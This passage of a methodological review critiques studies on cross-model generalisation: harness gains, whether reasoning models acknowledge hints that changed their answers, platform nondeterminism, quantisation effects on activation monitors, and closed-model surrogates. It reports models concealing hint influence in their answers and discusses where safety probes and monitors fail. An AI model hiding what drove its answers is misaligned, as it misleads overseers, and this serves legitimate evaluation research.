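| Procedure | DeepSeek, 400 tasks | Cost per task | DeepSeek, 99 tasks | Qwen3, 99 tasks |
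|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 15.50% | $0.002 | 15.15% | 17.17% |
| Written reasoning | 30.00% | $0.004 | 32.32% | 28.28% |
| Pipeline | 57.50% | $0.25 | 59.60% | 48.48% |
| Orchestrator | 67.25% | $0.62 | 69.70% | 54.55% |

The order is the same in both models, but DeepSeek gained 54.5 points from single call to orchestrator, while Qwen3 gained 37.4. Moghe and Chin conclude that the harness, rather than the specific model, drives the gains. The results support a narrower claim, that the harness helps both models and helps DeepSeek more.

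The last step is the least certain. With Qwen3, the orchestrator solved six more tasks than the pipeline, a gain of 6.06 percentage points (95% interval 0.00 to 12.12). Moghe and Chin attribute the wide interval to the small number of tasks. They say that one additional model isn't a definitive test of generality and suggest trying a model that isn't a mixture of experts. By the formula for a run of successes, one success in one new family puts the lower bound on the success rate at 5%. DeepSeek doesn't count as a second success because Moghe and Chin designed the procedures on it.

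Moghe and Chin chose the pipeline's settings by looking at DeepSeek's results on the 400 test tasks, then used nearly the same settings for Qwen3. This unequal tuning could account for some of DeepSeek's larger gain. They argue that nearby settings gave similar results, which makes a large effect less likely, but those results also came from DeepSeek.

Each procedure had the same budget on both models, but budgets differed between procedures. The orchestrator costs as much as about 155 calls with written reasoning, and it submits two answers where the single-call procedures submit one. The second answer added only 2.75 points to the pipeline's score, but the extra calls could matter much more. To show that the gain comes from how the calls are organised, a researcher would spend the same $0.62 on repeated attempts with written reasoning and use an equally good rule to choose between them.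 Running that comparison on both models would also show whether Qwen3 benefits less from this harness or from extra computation in general.

The tasks are public, so both models may have seen some of them during training. Comparing procedures within a model removes this advantage if it helps every procedure equally, but not if a more elaborate procedure is better at bringing out a memorised solution.

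### Do models acknowledge what changed their answer?

Trace measures raise a different problem, because their values can vary widely between models without showing whether the models differ or the measure works differently on each. In the broadest example, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers.

Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 runs with the five hints that add text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. A second classifier searched the chains of thought for phrases such as "professor believes" and passed those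 without a match to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the model reads | Influenced runs | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
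| Grader | The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | This comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, a visual pattern, moved the hinted answer to position A. It influenced only 186 runs, and Young left it out of these rates.

The results for individual models range from 39.7% to 89.9%.

| Model | Vendor | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, second classifier |
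|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 60.9% | 67.4% |
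| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Young calls these nine vendors "architectural families". His table lists Nemotron as dense, but he describes it in the text as a Transformer-Mamba hybrid. The table also lists Seed as dense, although Seed's architecture is undisclosed. Because the sample includes only one known hybrid, the study can't show whether acknowledgment depends on computational class.

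The results also don't support Young's conclusion that model family predicts acknowledgment better than size does. The number of active parameters accounts for only 7% of the variation, but vendor seems to predict no more. Three vendors have two models each, and those pairs differ by 15.1, 12.0 and 24.1 points, an average of 17.1. The average difference across all 66 possible pairs of models is 16.5. Young suggests that newer training explains the improvement within the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs. That is plausible, but two pairs aren't enough to separate the effect of training from everything else that changed.

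The two classifiers' overall results differ by 12.9 points (69.7% against 82.6%), and the gap is much larger for some models. Switching classifiers moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B from third to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.67, although Young describes them as stable.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each classifier counts. The phrase search accepts a mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model mentions the professor's opinion and then gives an unrelated argument for the same answer, the phrase search counts an acknowledgment and Sonnet may not. This would explain why the largest gap, 43 points, is for the sycophancy hint.

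The wording of the hints also matters. Yanda Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judge and the served version of the model may also have differed. Rates from separate studies therefore shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so he couldn't measure how often models switch to the target answer by chance. As a rough estimate, models switched in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%) with the visual pattern hint, compared with 11% with the consistency hint. If 186 of the 650 consistency switches happened by chance, and models acknowledged the hint in none of those, the acknowledgment rate among the other 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Running each question several times without a hint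 would measure the chance rate directly.

### The gap between reasoning and answer

Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. Every model used them more often in the reasoning, and on average they appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

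Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised. A simpler explanation is that some models give short final answers. The prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a reply of just the letter B cannot mention a professor. Asking every model for a two-sentence justification, or comparing only answers of similar length, would help distinguish suppression from brevity. Whatever the cause, users of products that hide the reasoning will miss most acknowledgments.

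### When the measure is valid but the result varies

A measure can work and still give different results in different models, as with the truth probe. The acknowledgment measure's results range from 39.7% to 89.9%, but it can still generalise, provided its errors are similar in every model.

Suppose a judge detects a share s of the real acknowledgments and wrongly reports one in a share f of the other traces. If the true rate is q, the judge will report

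sq + f(1 − q).

If the judge detects 90% of real acknowledgments (s = 0.9) and wrongly reports one in 10% of the responses that have none (f = 0.1), a model with a true rate of 40% scores 42%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 82%. These scores are slightly off, but they preserve the models' order and most of the difference between them. If the second model phrases its acknowledgments unusually and the judge detects only half of them, its score falls to 46%, close to the first model's 42%. Similar scores across families can therefore result from a measure that has failed in one of them.

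The length of the reasoning could cause such errors. The three-model panel in Young's second classifier received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median trace is 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B, so the panel received all of a typical MiniMax trace but only about a quarter of a typical OLMo trace. If the models mention hints equally often but at different points, the panel will detect more of MiniMax's mentions.

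Agreement between two classifiers, which Young used in place of hand-labelled examples, doesn't show that either is accurate, because both may miss the same phrasing. A more direct check would be for people to label perhaps a hundred influenced traces from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Those labels could be used to estimate s and f for each model and then correct the rates with the formula.

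The mix of hints also needs to be the same for every model. Hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model, so each model's overall rate comes from a different set of questions and hints. Suppose two models acknowledge hints at the same rates, 80% for grader hints and 40% for consistency hints. If nine-tenths of the first model's influenced runs involve the grader, but only half of the second model's do, their overall rates are 76% and 60%. Reporting each hint separately, or giving each hint the same weight in every model, removes this difference.

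## Checking that results hold on different platforms

A model's score depends on both its weights and the platform that runs them (the hardware, software, precision and provider), but comparisons between models usually attribute the score to the weights alone. If a researcher tests Llama on her own GPUs and Mamba through a hosting company, a difference between their scores may come from the platforms.

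### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, their sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

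Every layer of a language model computes many such sums. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and GPU software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of additions for one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how this affects matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, and how small errors pass from layer to layer. The type and number of GPUs also matter, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

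Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that hosted models answer the same prompt differently mainly because server load varies. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post about the same analysis, adds that a well-written implementation gives identical results when the batch stays the same. A researcher who reruns one batch on her own machine and gets identical answers therefore hasn't shown that the answers would stay the same with a different batch size. The post also reports a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, without random sampling, produced 80 different completions. The completions first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

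Researchers often try to avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token. Yuan and colleagues show the point at which two greedy runs on the same question diverged:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The other candidates include "'m" and "'ve", so the preceding word was almost certainly "I". One run produced "I know" and the other "I have".

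A single rounding step can explain a shift of three percentage points. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The difference between "know" and "have" is ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly 0 in the second. The ratio of "need" to "have" barely changes, so only the logit for "know" moved. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the logit for "know" moved by the smallest amount the format allows.

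After that token, the two runs process different text. "I know" might lead to a remembered formula, while "I have" might lead to a restatement of the given quantities. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the two chains of thought can use different methods and reach different answers.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 platforms, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the platforms, in percentage points.

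| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, over 90% of the distilled Qwen's responses diverged in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about a point. Most of the changes must have either not affected whether the answer was correct or cancelled each other out. Measures of the reasoning itself are more sensitive to these changes. On AIME, the standard deviation of this model's response length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

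FP32 nearly removes the problem, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing weights in BF16 and computing in FP32. Researchers can also sample many answers and average the results. With 64 samples per AIME problem, the distilled Qwen's accuracy varied across platforms by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so FP32 no longer had a visible advantage. All four models tested are dense transformers, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other architectures.

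### Different prompts, settings and hosts

Hosts can also give the same weights different prompts. A chat template turns a conversation into the text the model receives, adding markers for each turn and sometimes a system message. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begins with a system message identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The prompt for the distilled models has no system message and ends with a marker that opens the reasoning. If a host left that marker out, the model might answer without reasoning first.

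Sampling settings also differ between hosts. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, the host applies its own default. Hosts may also cut long prompts to fit a context limit or stop long answers early. Serving software can have bugs too, such as failing to apply the requested level of reasoning effort.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon's Bedrock service trailed the best host on each benchmark, by 6.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (science questions), 10% on AIME 2025 and 4.9% on IFBench (instruction following). Google's Vertex AI was also 10% behind on AIME.

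Comparing one host with the best of many exaggerates the gap, because the best score is partly luck. But Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that each AIME score averages 32 runs. For a model near 90% accuracy on 30 problems, random sampling would give a standard error of at most about one point, so luck can't explain the AIME gap. The comparison doesn't show which part of the platform caused it. Durner notes that the hosts' accuracies have since risen, which suggests that at least some of the loss came from fixable faults. A gap this large could easily hide a difference between model families or be mistaken for one.

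### Which differences reach the activations

White-box methods are exposed to only some of these differences.

| Difference between platforms | Effect on activations |
|---|---|
| Order of additions | Tiny changes in every layer |
| BF16, FP16 or FP32 | Small changes in every layer |
| Quantised weights | Larger changes, because the weights differ |
| Chat template or shortened prompt | Potentially large changes, because the model reads different tokens |
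| Sampling settings | None until the model picks a different token |
| Output limit | None for the tokens it does produce |

A researcher can separate numerical effects from differences in the text by running the same fixed text through both platforms instead of letting each model write its own. The truth probe already uses fixed text, so differences in generated tokens can't affect it. But it reads the last token, and a template that adds a closing marker would change which token that is. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference could also send a token to a different expert when the router scores two experts almost equally, which would change the token's activations much more than rounding alone.

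Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, so the weights are no longer identical. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for properties such as harmful requests on two models, then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions. In 840 tests with quantised models, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the type of quantisation, and no probe fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC much more, with median losses of 0.037 to 0.057, and about 14% of those tests fell below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning. Duan's 840 tests cover only two models, and three of the five quantisation methods were tested on only one of them.

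AUROC can also miss a practical failure. If quantisation raises every probe score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a fixed alarm threshold is now in the wrong place. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a constructed example in which such a shift lowers accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 and leaves AUROC unchanged. Anyone deploying a fitted probe should therefore check its accuracy at the threshold they will use.

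Researchers often compare a direction fitted in the original model with one fitted in the quantised model by computing the cosine between them. Two estimates from different prompts would disagree somewhat even without quantisation. Varshney gives their expected cosine as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts in each class, d is the width of the activations, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a class along one coordinate. With 89 prompts per class, a width of 1,536 and a measured ρ of 61.3, κ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

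Varshney applied this idea to the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using simulated quantisation. At 4 bits, the cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.965, lower than the 0.980 between directions fitted in the 4-bit model on separate halves of the prompts. The gap was more than twice the spread between splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine similarity with the original was 0.9999. Varshney reported this as "no detected movement" rather than preservation, because the test could have missed a small rotation.

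A rotated direction can still be useful. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) fitted steering vectors separately in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models. The 4-bit vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990 with the 16-bit ones, and steering had broadly similar effects across the versions. This design tests whether the finding recurs after quantisation, not whether a vector fitted at 16-bit still works in the quantised models.

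Quantisation sometimes damaged the model more than steering did. Before any steering, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 36.5% at 4 bits. Bhandari and Wade say that the other three models varied by under four points, although their figures for Gemma range from 76.7% to 82.4%. A researcher who tested a reasoning method on 4-bit Mistral and 16-bit Llama could mistake the effect of quantisation for a difference between model families.

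### A study that found reasoning independent of infrastructure

De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim that platforms don't matter, in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models*. They ran models on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, a university cluster and the cloud service Nebius, and report "<3% variance" across the three. They conclude that reasoning quality is a property of the model rather than the infrastructure.

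The evidence for that figure is a comparison of two models' average scores on 19 problems, run on two of the three platforms. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.593 on the supercomputer and 0.576 on the cluster, a fall of 2.9%. Phi-3 scored 0.623 and 0.616, a fall of 1.1%. None of the models tested on the Nebius cloud ran on another platform, so the study provides no direct comparison between the cloud and the other two. The authors also give a "mean absolute variance" of 1.2%, which is the average difference in raw score (0.012). The average percentage fall is 2.0%.

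Mistral-7B also ran on both the supercomputer and the cluster, but the comparison leaves it out. Its score rose 6.7%, from 0.357 to 0.381, which is more than twice the stated limit.

The Phi-3 comparison may involve two different models. The cluster ran Phi-3-mini. The description of the supercomputer experiments and the list of models both name Phi-3-small-8k-instruct, but later tables list the supercomputer model as Phi-3-mini. The name Phi-3-small may be a slip, because the list gives that model 3.8 billion parameters, which is the size of Phi-3-mini. Unless the authors can confirm from their logs which checkpoint they used, the 1.1% can't count as evidence about platforms.

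That leaves LLaMA. The paper doesn't print its score on each problem, but it does give averages for eight subjects.

| Subject | Supercomputer | Cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.661 | 0.656 | −0.005 |
| Mathematics | 0.586 | 0.590 | +0.004 |
| Chemistry | 0.606 | 0.540 | −0.066 |
| Economics | 0.767 | 0.795 | +0.028 |
| Statistics | 0.514 | 0.561 | +0.047 |
| Biology | 0.511 | 0.460 | −0.051 |
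| Calculus | 0.615 | 0.602 | −0.013 |
| Optimisation | 0.411 | 0.341 | −0.070 |

The differences average −0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 0.015, and the 95% interval runs from −0.052 to +0.020, or about −9% to +3% of the supercomputer score. The data are compatible with no platform effect, but also with a loss three times the stated limit.

The design also made a large difference unlikely. Both platforms used Nvidia GPUs of the same generation (H100 and H200) with the same serving software, vLLM. Answers stopped at 300 tokens, so a flipped token had little later reasoning to change. The score is the similarity between numerical representations of the model's answer and the reference solution, so a wrong number in an otherwise similar answer may barely lower it.

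De Curtò and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They limit the finding to hardware with consistent serving settings and say they don't claim reproducibility across software implementations. Their data support a still narrower claim, that LLaMA-3.1-8B's average score did not change much between two similar GPU systems.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether two scores differ. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the scores are the same, since a very small study would rarely find one. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

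The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. She should choose it before seeing the results and keep it well below the effect she wants to claim. If a reasoning method gains six points, a platform margin of five would be useless. She then runs the same problems on both platforms, computes the average difference d and its standard error SE, and tests against both ends of the margin:

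t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (Δ − d) / SE.

A large t₁ rules out a loss bigger than the margin, and a large t₂ rules out a gain bigger than the margin. If both exceed the critical value for a one-sided 5% test, about 1.65 in a large sample, she can call the platforms equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ gives the same result.

For LLaMA, a 3% margin is 0.0178. With only eight subject averages, the critical value is 1.90, while t₁ is 0.13 and t₂ is 2.20. The data therefore rule out a gain of more than 3% on the cluster but not a loss of more than 3%, so the equivalence test fails.

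If the platforms are truly identical, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = 8.6 × (s/Δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single problem. The 8.6 comes from (1.645 + 1.282)², which combines the 5% error rate at each end with the 80% chance of passing. The paper's 19 problems give two or three per subject, so a spread of 0.043 between subjects suggests an s of about 0.067. The table shows the number of problems needed for a 3% margin, including a case with a small real difference.

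| Spread on single problems | Platforms identical | True difference of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 270 | 440 |

Even the study's extended set of 79 problems would have been too small. Questions scored as right or wrong usually require a larger set. If one answer in ten changes between right and wrong across platforms, s is about 0.32, and a margin of three percentage points requires about 950 questions.

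Bhandari and Wade used this test to check whether quantisation changes how much accuracy a model loses when they steer its sentiment. They set a margin of three points in advance. For 8-bit models, the average change over three models was −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7, which is within the margin and so counts as equivalent. For 4-bit models, the interval ran from −6.7 to +3.3, so the result was inconclusive. No single model gave a conclusive result at either precision. They had planned to pool 12 combinations of model and steering target, so they treat the three-model result as descriptive.

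The same test applies to a claim that two architectures perform equally well, though a general claim also needs enough separate families.

### What to record

Another team can only check a result across platforms if the original researchers recorded theirs.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Full checkpoint name and revision, tokenizer version, any adapters |
| Prompt | The complete text after the chat template, including any system message |
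| Precision | Formats for storing weights and for computing, quantisation method |
| Software | Versions of the serving and numerical libraries, non-default options |
| Hardware | GPU type and number, batch size |
| Sampling | Temperature and other sampling settings, random seed, answers per question, reasoning effort |
| Limits | Maximum prompt and output lengths, share of prompts and answers cut off |
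| Provider | Host and date of each request |
| Scoring | Version of the scoring code, all raw outputs |
| White-box access | Layer, exact activation and token position, precision of saved activations |

Software should write these settings into every result file, because people forget to update them by hand. Bhandari and Wade's files record the PyTorch and Transformers versions and the GPU model for each run. They also kept the generated answers, so when they found that their scoring code was misreading some correct ones, they could rescore the stored text without running the models again. The rescoring changed 1,644 verdicts.

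Researchers who access models through a service such as OpenRouter, which Young used for the faithfulness study, should save the name of the host that served each request. They should also save the date, because a vendor may change a model without announcing it.

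## What can be claimed about closed models behind vendor APIs

A researcher who runs open weights can fill in every row of that record, but one who uses a closed model through its vendor's API has to leave several blank. She gets back only text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities, and has to rely on the vendor to say which model produced it.

### What the API withholds

Each thing that a vendor keeps back blocks a particular claim.

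| Withheld | Claim it blocks |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The method works in another computational class |
| Lineage, training data and teachers | The closed model is a separate family from the rest of the sample |
| Activations | A direction, feature or circuit found elsewhere also exists in this model |
| Log-probabilities | A change to the prompt shifted the model's confidence by a given amount |
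| Full reasoning trace | The model did or didn't acknowledge a hint while reasoning |
| Exact version served | Another team has repeated the experiment on the same model |

For closed models, the most important missing detail is the architecture. If a reasoning procedure works on one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it has worked for three vendors, but all three models may belong to the same computational class. Lineage is nearly as hard to establish. Output-based distances like those of Yax and colleagues can suggest which models a closed model is related to, but can't prove shared descent.

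Some vendors return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A trace measure applied to the summary reflects the summarizer as well as the model. For example, suppose a prompt hints at an answer by attributing it to a Stanford professor. If the model mentioned the professor in its reasoning but the summary left him out, the researcher would wrongly record that the model failed to acknowledge the hint.

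Access to log-probabilities varies widely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model served by one host. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each position. Those endpoints served all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models and many open-weight ones.

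Facts about vendor APIs go out of date quickly. Chauvin and colleagues found that within an hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made single-token tests more expensive. A researcher should therefore read the vendor's documentation when she starts a study and keep a dated copy. She needs to know whether the API returns log-probabilities and full reasoning, whether the model's name refers to a fixed snapshot or the current version, and when the vendor plans to retire the model. She should also check whether the terms of use allow her experiment, especially if she wants to train another model on the outputs.

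### Matching the claim to the access

The truth-probe example shows how the possible claims change with access.

| Access | Strongest claim about truth |
|---|---|
| Text only | The model labels negated statements correctly 90% of the time |
| Log-probabilities | P(True) ranks true statements above false ones |
| Log-probabilities and an open surrogate | Deleting the same sentences changes both models' confidence in similar ways |
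| Supervised internal access | The closed model has a linear truth direction |

Text output is enough to test whether an answering procedure raises accuracy, but it is a poor way to measure a model's confidence. Suppose a model answers "true" in 98% of samples and "false" in the rest. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false", are ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9. An estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.7, which would be too large to detect most effects of deleting a sentence. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 samples for each version of each prompt, whereas an API that returns log-probabilities gives the log-odds in one call.

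Under supervised internal access, the vendor runs an outside researcher's experiment on its own machines, or lets her run it there, without releasing the weights. For the truth probe, she would supply the statements, the code and the failure threshold, and get back a score for every statement. Because she can't inspect the run, she should build in checks, such as a training set with randomly shuffled labels. A probe trained on that set should score at chance on new statements, so a high score would mean the code or the data handling is faulty. She could then claim that the finding recurs in the closed model, but readers would still have to trust that the experiment used the model the vendor sells.

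### Why two log-probabilities are enough

Log-probabilities are useful because the difference between two of them corresponds to a quantity inside the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, uses this correspondence to test whether an open surrogate model can explain a closed one.

Let z be the model's final vector at the last token, after normalisation. Every token t in the vocabulary has a fixed vector uₜ, and its logit is z·uₜ. The log-probability is

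log P(t) = z·uₜ − C, where C = log Σ exp(z·uₛ)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An API that returns 20 log-probabilities doesn't reveal C, so nobody can recover the logits from them. But C is the same for every token, and it cancels when we subtract:

log P(true) − log P(false) = (z·u_true − C) − (z·u_false − C) = z·(u_true − u_false).

For example, let z = (2, 1), u_true = (2, 1) and u_false = (1, 1), which gives logits of 5 and 3. If the only other token has a logit of 1, C is 5.14. Adding a fourth token with a logit of 6 raises C to 6.35 and makes both answers less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities stays at 2.

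| | Logit | Log-probability, three tokens | Log-probability, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | 5 | −0.14 | −1.35 |
| "false" | 3 | −2.14 | −3.35 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The difference is the dot product of z and the readout direction v = u_true − u_false, which here is (1, 0). An outsider can measure it without seeing z or v.

She can also delete a sentence from the prompt and measure how far the log-odds move, which Chlenski and colleagues call the sentence's attribution. If the deletion changes z to (0.5, 3), the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5 and the attribution is 1.5. The deletion has subtracted (1.5, −2) from z, a vector with length 2.5 and a cosine of 0.6 with v. The attribution is the product of these two numbers, 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. A change of the same length at right angles to v would have an attribution of 0. The API reveals only the product, so the internal change may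 be large even when the attribution is small.

In the experiments, the researchers add up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, such as "True" and "TRUE". C still cancels, but summing makes the result only approximately a projection onto one direction.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues define four measures of how well a surrogate model stands in for a target. Each is an r², the squared correlation between two sets of numbers.

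- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds on the same prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions for the same deletions.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal signal, such as attention, in both models.
- Cross-level fidelity compares an internal signal in the surrogate with the target's attributions.

Prediction and attribution fidelity require only log-probabilities. Cross-level fidelity also requires the surrogate's weights. Mechanistic fidelity requires the weights of both the surrogate and the target, so outsiders cannot compute it for a closed target.

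The reason for using r² is geometric. If a linear map carried the surrogate's representations onto the target's and also matched their readout directions, the two models' attributions would be proportional and r² would be 1. A low r² therefore rules out a close map of that kind, though a map could still carry over some other direction, as the learned maps between open models did.

The main test uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages with a true-or-false question about each. The eleven models come from four families, grouped by vendor: four Qwen models, four Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, making 27,516 deletions per model, then repeated the test with 10,000 deletions of single words. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

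| Quantity compared | Sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Length of the change in z | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Cosine between that change and v | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| One model's attention and another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Attention is the most similar signal across models but is almost useless for predicting attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access–validity inversion" because the signals that need the most access are the least informative about cause and effect. Someone studying a closed model would therefore learn little about what drives its answer from a claim that an open model attends to the same words.

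Part of that contrast comes from the measures. Attention weights can't be negative, while an attribution can point towards "true" or "false", so attention could track how much a sentence matters and still have zero correlation with attributions. Even when only the size of the attributions is considered, their relationship with average attention is weak, with an r² of 0.20, or 0.14 on passage sentences alone. The high agreement on the length of the change partly reflects the fact that deleting an instruction changes every model's representation a lot. On passage sentences alone, that agreement falls from 0.843 to 0.599.

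The attribution result holds up well. When the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role in the prompt and the same answers, agreement was still 0.175, mostly because deleting the question affects all models alike. On passage sentences, shuffled agreement was only 0.017, compared with 0.404 for the real attributions. API noise can't explain why agreement falls short of 1, since repeated runs put the ceiling for every pair at 0.913 or higher.

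### How much of this concerns closed models

Chlenski and colleagues count six of their eleven models as closed, but only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite have unpublished weights. The other three are Llama models, which the researchers used through an API because they lacked the computing power to run them. The median attribution fidelity of 0.404 between open and closed models therefore partly reflects comparisons between open models and larger open models.

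The study excluded Claude and GPT-5 models because, according to the paper, neither family gives users any log-probabilities. One could in principle estimate the log-odds from text, but at 5,000 samples per prompt, repeating the sentence test on BoolQ would take more than 150 million calls per model.

Log-probabilities can be missing even where the API supports them. The hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model was nearly certain of "true", "false" sometimes wasn't among them. Chlenski and colleagues excluded those cases, which left a median of 75% of deletions in the comparisons involving GPT-4.1. The model was most confident in the excluded cases, so the results describe its less certain answers better. Filling the gaps with an extreme value instead lowered the open-to-closed attribution median from 0.404 to 0.165. The researchers reasonably treat that decrease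 as an artefact, because the filled-in values made up 15% of GPT-4.1's attributions but 81% of their variance.

The method also depends on a fixed set of answers. When a model writes an essay, no single pair of tokens represents its decision. Models that reason before answering are also a problem, because the log-odds of the answer depend on which chain of thought the model sampled. Predictions also ranked above attributions on three other benchmarks, but those are all classification tasks too.

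### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

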